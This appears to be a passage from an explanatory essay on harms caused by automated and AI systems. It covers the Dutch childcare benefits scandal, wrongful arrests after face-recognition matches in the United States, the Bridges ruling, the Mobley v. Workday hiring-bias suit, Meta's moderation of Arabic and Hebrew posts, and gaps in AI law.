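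In *Unprecedented Injustice*, published in December 2020, the parliamentary committee that questioned ministers and officials concluded that the authorities had violated basic principles of the rule of law. It criticised parliament and the administrative courts as well as the tax authority. The government resigned the following month. Parents had faced debts of tens of thousands of euros, and many lost homes, jobs or relationships.

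Well over a thousand children of affected parents also spent time in care. Statistics Netherlands later compared affected families with similar ones and found no sign that the scandal had made such placements more common, though the number is often quoted as a consequence of it. Individual families may still have lost children because of the scandal, since a comparison of averages cannot rule that out.

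About 69,500 parents had applied for redress by the deadline at the end of 2023, according to a government progress report in the Officiële bekendmakingen, the Dutch state's official publications. Not all of them turned out to be victims, but those who were receive compensation for the authority's mistakes, an amount for non-material harm, and 25% of the sum they lost for material damage. Parents with greater losses can claim more through separate routes. Palmen (2026), the state secretary in charge of the recovery, describes further schemes for debts and for affected children, former partners and bereaved relatives.

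The Dutch government said it aimed to have compensated all parents by the end of 2027, but that slow handling of objections could delay this, in answers the senate published in March (Eerste Kamer, 2026). Ministerie van Financiën's *Brief van de staatssecretaris van Financiën* (2026), a July letter to parliament, responds to questions about a new Council of State ruling and newspaper reports that some parents may have received too much. Some overpayment is hard to avoid in a scheme meant to be generous, and calculating each loss exactly would presumably have taken even longer.

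Australia's Robodebt scheme did similar damage without any training data. It used a fixed formula to spread people's annual income evenly over the year, then demanded repayment from those whose actual earnings had varied.

### Robert Williams and the Detroit police

In January 2020 Detroit police arrested Robert Williams, a Black man, for a theft he had nothing to do with. It was the first publicly reported case in the United States of a wrongful arrest after a false face recognition match. ACLU's *Williams v. City of Detroit*, by the civil liberties organisation that represented him, describes how the error travelled from a search result to a cell:

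1. In 2018 a thief took several watches from a shop. Detectives sent a blurry still from the shop's video to the state police.
2. The state police ran a face recognition search, which returned an expired driving licence photograph of Williams as a possible match.
3. Detectives put that photograph in a lineup and showed it to a security contractor for the shop. The contractor had not been there on the day and knew the thief only from the same video.
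4. The contractor picked Williams. A detective applied for an arrest warrant and left out facts that would have alerted the magistrate to how unreliable the search and the lineup were.
5. Officers arrested Williams outside his home, in front of his wife and two young daughters, and held him for 30 hours.

The software made the first mistake, but people could have caught it at three later points. The lineup looks like independent confirmation, and in this case it was close to worthless. Suppose that half the people a search returns are guilty, and that a witness picks a guilty person from a lineup 80% of the time. If the witness would pick an ordinary innocent person only 10% of the time, being picked raises the probability of guilt from 50% to 89%:

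0.5 × 0.8 / (0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.1) = 0.89

But a face search finds people who look like the suspect. If the witness would pick an innocent lookalike 60% of the time, the probability rises only to 57%. Yu and Wessler, who work for the ACLU, count at least seven wrongful arrests that followed such a lineup.

Williams sued in 2021, and the city settled in June 2024, so no judge ruled on his account. White (2024), in *Facial recognition technology incorrectly flagged a man as a shoplifting suspect*, reported that Williams would receive $300,000. Under the settlement, the police may not arrest anyone on a face match alone, or hold a lineup based on a match without independent evidence linking the person to the crime. According to the ACLU (2024), they also had to train investigators on the technology's higher error rates for people of colour and review every case since 2017 in which they had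 used it to get a warrant. They must tell the prosecutor if a match, with or without a lineup, was the only evidence. A federal court can enforce the agreement for four years.

The settlement seems to have changed how the police use face recognition. BridgeDetroit, a local news outlet, reports that they ran nine searches in 2025, down from 28 in 2024 and roughly 100 in 2023. Only one of the nine produced a lead. The department says it has finished reviewing old cases, but it could not immediately give BridgeDetroit a summary of the findings, so the public does not know whether other people were in Williams's position.

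Detroit's earlier policy, in place since 2019, had been less effective. It said that a facial recognition match was only a lead and could never be the sole basis for an arrest. In February 2023 officers nevertheless arrested Porcha Woodruff, who was eight months pregnant, for a carjacking and kept her in jail for 10 hours. The police admitted that they had the wrong person. In 2025 a federal judge called the arrest "troubling for many reasons" but dismissed her suit against the officer who had prepared the warrant. Insurance Journal's *Judge Dismisses Lawsuit Against Detroit Officer in Facial Recognition Arrest* (2025) explains that her lawyer had not shown that the officer lacked probable cause, the level of evidence that American law requires for an arrest. The admitted mistake was therefore not enough for her to win compensation from the officer.

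### The American count and the newest cases

In June 2026, the ACLU's *Florida Man Sues Police Over Wrongful Arrest* counted 15 people publicly known to have been wrongfully arrested in cases involving face recognition. Its list of states where police made these arrests does not include Kentucky, where another case has since reached a judge, so the total is now at least 16. The Federation of American Scientists' *Face Recognition Performance, Bias, and the Limits of Technical Fixes* gave a lower count of at least nine documented cases as of March 2026, and judged the errors to be "as much human as machine".

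The Kentucky plaintiff is Alain Vizcay Osorio, whom police in Florence arrested over a fraudulent cheque. Prosecutors dropped the charges after he showed that he had not been at the bank. He alleges that the detective relied on a face match alone, against department policy. The detective denies wrongdoing. On 6 November 2026 a federal judge refused to dismiss the suit and wrote that the Constitution forbids arrests "based on nothing more than an uncorroborated conclusion by AI". ID Tech's *Judge Lets Wrongful-Arrest Suit Over Face Recognition Match Proceed* (2026) adds that the detective does not, for now, have the immunity that often protects American officials from lawsuits. The judge has not decided whether Osorio's allegations are true.

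The Kentucky case differs from Woodruff's mainly in what each judge thought the warrant application had left out. The Kentucky judge saw "good reason" to think that no magistrate would have issued the warrant if the application had fully explained how the detective identified Osorio. In Woodruff's case, the judge found that the officer had not immediately known of evidence that would have cleared her. An officer who looks no further than the match may therefore be in a better legal position than one who finds contrary evidence and conceals it, which would give officers an odd incentive not to investigate further.

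Several of the other recent plaintiffs lived hundreds of miles from the crime:

- Kimberlee Williams, from Oklahoma, spent six months in jail over bank frauds in Maryland, a state she had never visited. A bank investigator had emailed a picture of the suspect to a list of police and private investigators. Somebody on the list ran a search and sent back her name, and detectives then compared the photographs by eye. Officers arrested her in 2021, but Yu and Wessler made the case public only in 2026.
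- Robert Dillon, a crab fisherman, lives more than 300 miles from the Florida restaurant where a man tried to lure a child. In his suit, filed in June 2026, he alleges that police did not tell the court that a restaurant employee had called the suspect a regular, or that a search of number plate cameras had found no trace of his car nearby. Prosecutors dropped the charges.
- Angela Lipps, whom US marshals arrested in Tennessee in July 2025 on a warrant from Fargo, North Dakota, is suing the city for $10 million. She says she did not look like the suspect on the video. The television network A&E reports that, on her account, police had searched with the photograph on a fake identity card. The city does not comment on pending cases.

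Yu and Wessler write that most of the people wrongly arrested are Black. This could be because face recognition makes more false matches for Black people, as NIST and others have measured, but also because police mostly search for Black suspects. In Detroit, all nine searches in 2025 were for Black men, and in 2020 all but four of the people the police were trying to identify were Black. Even if the program had equal error rates across races, most of the people wrongly arrested there would have been Black.

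Dillon and Kimberlee Williams are white. Biometric Update's *Wrongful arrest based on false FRT match sparks lawsuit from Florida man* suggests that more cases like theirs could weaken the argument that the technology is biased, and notes that the best programs now show very small differences between groups. But a few white victims are weak evidence against bias, since a program can misidentify people in every group and still misidentify some groups more often. Nobody has traced any of these arrests to a shortage of faces in a program's training data. Doing so would require the supplier's data and a rerun of the search. None of the lawsuits has needed either, because American courts have asked whether the police had enough evidence, not why the program was wrong.

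### Bridges and the duty to check

A British court has ruled on the question that the American courts did not address. In December 2017, South Wales Police scanned the faces of passers-by in a Cardiff shopping street and compared them with a watchlist. They did the same the following March at a protest outside an arms fair. Ed Bridges, a civil liberties campaigner, was present both times. The program did not mistake him for anyone, but he complained that the police had processed his face at all.

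In August 2020 the Court of Appeal found for him on three points. The rules gave individual officers too much discretion over whom to put on a watchlist and where to use the cameras, so the interference with his private life was not "in accordance with the law", as Article 8 of the European Convention on Human Rights requires. The force's data protection impact assessment was deficient. The force had also breached the public sector equality duty, which requires British public authorities to consider how their actions affect equality, because it had never tried to find out whether the program was biased by race or sex.

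The judges did not find that the system was biased, and they could not have done so on the evidence, because the supplier would not reveal its training data for reasons of commercial confidentiality. The court called that understandable but held that the police still had to meet their own duty, which they could not delegate. Under the same duty, a British council could not defend a scoring program against someone in Samira's position by saying that the contractor keeps the details secret. The claimant would not have to prove the bias herself to show that the council had failed to look for it.

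Bridges won a declaration that the police had acted unlawfully, but he received no money. The court rejected his argument that the scanning was disproportionate, so the force could resume it under better rules. The force and London's Metropolitan Police later had NPL test their live program. But police chiefs restored the lower match threshold for database searches, which shows that a duty to investigate bias does not guarantee that anyone will act on the findings.

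### Mobley v. Workday

Workday sells software that large employers use to receive and screen job applications. Derek Mobley, who sued the company in 2023, says he applied for more than 100 roles through this software without success, according to CXM's *What the Workday Ruling Means for AI Hiring Discrimination* (2026). He alleges that Workday's tools screened him out because of his race, age and disability. Title VII of the Civil Rights Act, the Age Discrimination in Employment Act and the Americans with Disabilities Act cover those grounds, according to Law360's *AARP Backs Disparate Impact Theory In AI Hiring Bias Suit*.

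Mobley's 100 rejections prove little by themselves. If each application had a 5% chance of success, independently of the others, the chance of 100 failures in a row would be 0.95^100, or about 0.6%. With a 2% chance of success, it would be about 13%. Nobody outside the case knows which success rate is closer to the truth, and the failures would not be independent if one program assessed all the applications. Mobley needs a comparison of success rates among many applicants from different groups, and Workday and its customers hold those data.

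The case has reached that stage slowly. Judge Rita Lin, who sits in the federal court in San Francisco, has made these rulings:

| Date | Ruling |
| --- | --- |
| July 2024 | Mobley may sue Workday as an agent of the employers that use its software |
| May 2025 | Applicants aged 40 or over may join the age claim as a group |
| Early 2026 | Federal age law protects applicants, and not just employees, against indirect discrimination |
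| June 2026 | Claims under California law and a disability claim may proceed, but a claim about Asian American applicants may not |
| July 2026 | Workday may not appeal immediately against the ruling on age |

The first ruling matters to anyone rejected by a supplier's program, because the supplier cannot automatically redirect their claims to each employer. Lin ruled on who can be sued and did not decide whether anyone had discriminated.

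The May 2025 order was a preliminary certification. Akin Gump's *District Court Grants Preliminary Certification of Collective Action for Discrimination Claim* (2025) explains that Judge Lin provisionally found the applicants to be in a similar situation. People have to opt in, and Bloomberg Government's *Workday AI Bias Suit to Go Forward as Age Claim Class Action* notes that Workday can still argue, after both sides have exchanged evidence, that their situations differ too much. Lin thought that all the claims depended on whether the recommendation system has a disparate impact on applicants over 40, and wrote that they will "rise and fall together", according to the law firm Fisher Phillips. The answer could therefore decide the claims of a very large number of people.

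Workday then argued in January 2026 that the age statute does not protect applicants against indirect discrimination, and two federal appeals courts have taken the same position. It added that an earlier decision to the contrary had relied on deference to a federal agency, which the Supreme Court no longer allows. HR Dive reports that Lin disagreed. In July she refused to let Workday appeal the point immediately, according to Law360's case listing, *Mobley v. Workday, Inc*, but Workday can still raise it in an appeal at the end of the case.

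The June ruling came after the plaintiffs had added new claims. Workday argued that California's law could not apply to people outside the state who were seeking jobs outside it. According to Maatman, Brown and Underwood in *California Federal Court Grants In Part And Denies In Part Workday’s Motion*, Lin rejected this argument because the plaintiffs allege that Workday designs, develops and operates its screening tools from its California headquarters. She also kept a claim that the software can screen people out using "proxy indicators" of illness or disability, such as gaps in employment. The claim for Asian American applicants failed because the plaintiffs had not followed the correct procedure for adding it.

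Workday calls the allegations false. In a statement carried by Claims Journal's *Workday Must Face California Lawsuit Over AI Bias in Job Screening Tools* (2026), it says that its tools make no hiring decisions, that they look "only at job qualifications, not protected traits", and that it tests them rigorously to confirm that they do not harm protected groups. The first point is stronger if employers often interview people whom the software has ranked low. Lin thinks the plaintiffs can leave that question aside at this stage because their complaint is about the recommendations themselves. The second point answers a claim of direct discrimination but does not settle an indirect one, since a gap in employment can look like a fact about qualifications and still correlate with disability. The testing could be a good answer if Workday produces the results.

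No court has found that Workday's software discriminated against anybody, and neither Mobley nor the people who joined him have received a remedy.

### Arabic and Hebrew posts in May 2021

During the fighting between Israel and Hamas in May 2021, many Palestinians complained that Facebook and Instagram had removed lawful posts. After its Oversight Board recommended a review, Meta, which owns both platforms, commissioned one from the consultancy BSR. BSR published its findings in September 2022. They are somewhat credible because they were unfavorable to Meta, though BSR depended on Meta for its data.

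BSR concluded that Meta's actions appeared to have harmed Palestinian users' freedom of expression, freedom of assembly, political participation and protection from discrimination. It found that Meta had moderated Arabic posts too strictly and Hebrew posts too loosely. Some of the causes were human mistakes. For example, a worker at an outside firm had put the hashtag for the Al-Aqsa mosque, one of the holiest places in Islam, on a list of blocked terms.

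Others lay in the classifiers, programs that estimate whether a post breaks the rules. Meta had a classifier for hostile speech in Arabic but none in Hebrew, so it screened Arabic posts for violations much more than Hebrew ones. The Arabic classifier was probably also less accurate for Palestinian dialect. It was trained on moderators' decisions, and Meta did not always send posts to people who understood their dialect. If a moderator misread a local expression as a threat, the classifier was trained on a wrong label, a problem much like the one with the Chicago tweets.

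Palestinians lost posts that broke no rule, while hostile posts about them in Hebrew were more likely to stay up. BSR found no intentional bias at Meta but several instances of unintentional bias.

Meta agreed to carry out 10 of BSR's 21 recommendations in full and four in part, and it built a Hebrew classifier for hostile speech. In October 2023, after the next war had begun, The Wall Street Journal reported that Meta was not yet using the classifier on Instagram comments because it did not have enough data for it to work properly. The Journal also reported that Meta had lowered the certainty it required before hiding comments from the Palestinian territories from 80% to 25%. Under the formula for weighing mistakes, an 80% threshold implies that wrongly hiding a comment is four times as bad as leaving a hostile one up, while a 25% threshold implies that leaving it up is three times as bad.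 Meta had good reason to worry about a surge of hateful comments, but it applied the lower threshold only to comments from the Palestinian territories.

### How common is such harm?

Two months later, Human Rights Watch published an analysis of 1,050 removals and other restrictions on Meta's platforms, 1,049 of which involved peaceful content in support of Palestinians. The organisation had asked people to send in their experiences and warned that the cases did not represent moderation as a whole. The cases show that Meta restricted a good deal of lawful speech, but they can't be used to work out what share of Palestinian posts it removed or how that compares with the share of Israeli posts.

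A collection of known cases cannot show how common a harm is, because the cases themselves don't show what share of the total became public. A wrongful arrest enters the ACLU's count only if the person learns that the police used face recognition, can prove their innocence, and finds an interested lawyer or reporter. Many people never learn that face recognition was used. According to the AI Incident Database's summary of a Washington Post investigation, some defendants did not know it had played a part in their arrest. The 16 known cases would imply about 32 such arrests in total if half become public, but 1,600 if one in a hundred does.

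For the same reason, the cases are a poor guide to the trend. Yu and Wessler write in a heading that wrongful arrests are increasing. The number of known wrongful arrests is certainly increasing, but their 14 cases are spread fairly evenly by date of arrest: two in 2019, one in 2020, two in each of the next four years and three in 2025. Kimberlee Williams's case took almost five years to become public, so more arrests from recent years may yet appear. The records also omit the number of searches and the number of correct matches. Without the number of searches, a rise in wrongful arrests could mean either that police make more mistakes or that they use the technology more. Detroit's police say they have no figures on how many searches led to an arrest or a conviction.

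More harm probably goes undetected in hiring than in policing. Surveys suggest that over 80% of American employers use AI tools in recruitment, yet there have been few lawsuits. Experts told Reuters that this may be because many applicants do not know that software assessed them. Unlike a wrongful arrest, a rejection email usually gives the person no sign that anything has gone wrong.

### Gaps in the law

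Britain has the Bridges judgment and an equality duty, but no law made specifically for AI. Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights called the existing rules "patchy and confused" in September 2026, after ten hearings and more than 70 written submissions. Witnesses had told it about systems that profile prisoners in ways that disproportionately affect Black and minority ethnic people, and others that flag workers for disciplinary action without reasonable cause. The committee did not investigate each system itself.

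Several regulators each cover some of the harms, but no single body co-ordinates them. The committee thinks that some victims will therefore get no redress, especially as many do not know that a system affected them. It also objects that large developers can pass liability on to the organisations that use their products, which may be unable to spot a fault. In Bridges, the court was right to hold the police responsible, but the company that knew what was in the training data was not a defendant.

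The committee wants a dedicated AI Bill, a new regulator, a ban on the most dangerous uses, and strong sanctions for organisations that damage people's rights. It would place responsibility on whoever is best able to prevent the harm. The government's reply was due in mid-November.

The European Union already has such a law, though not yet the part that would help Samira most. Article 10 of the AI Act covers the data behind high-risk systems, which include many used in policing, hiring and public benefits. Developers must use training data that are relevant, sufficiently representative and, as far as possible, free of errors. They must also look for biases likely to lead to unlawful discrimination and take steps to prevent them. Anyone who honestly checked the files in Samira's city would have found how unevenly inspectors had opened them.

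These duties were to apply from August 2026. The National Law Review reported that an amendment that came into force in July postponed them to 2 December 2027 for most uses of this kind, and to 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products such as medical devices. Until then, a European in Samira's position has to rely on older law. Older law can still lead to penalties, as the Dutch regulator fined the tax authority using only data protection law. But a fine goes to the state, and the Dutch parents are still waiting for some of their money six years after the regulator's findings.

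In the United States, federal agencies have moved in the other direction. In April 2025 President Trump ordered the Justice Department and the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission, which enforces the employment laws, to stop using disparate impact, the American form of indirect discrimination. In September the Associated Press reported that the commission would close its pending disparate-impact complaints. In December the Justice Department removed disparate impact from its rules for organisations that receive federal money.

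Congress wrote disparate impact into Title VII in 1991, and an executive order cannot repeal a statute, so people can still bring their own cases, as Mobley has. But they must now do so without the agency that used to investigate for free. That loss is serious when the evidence is a company's statistics, which an applicant can rarely get without suing. State law may provide some protection instead. Indiana now has a law similar to Detroit's rule on lineups, and a New Jersey committee has advanced a bill to limit face matches in arrest warrants. If Lin's June ruling stands, California's employment law will also cover applicants in other states and countries whenever the screening software runs from California.
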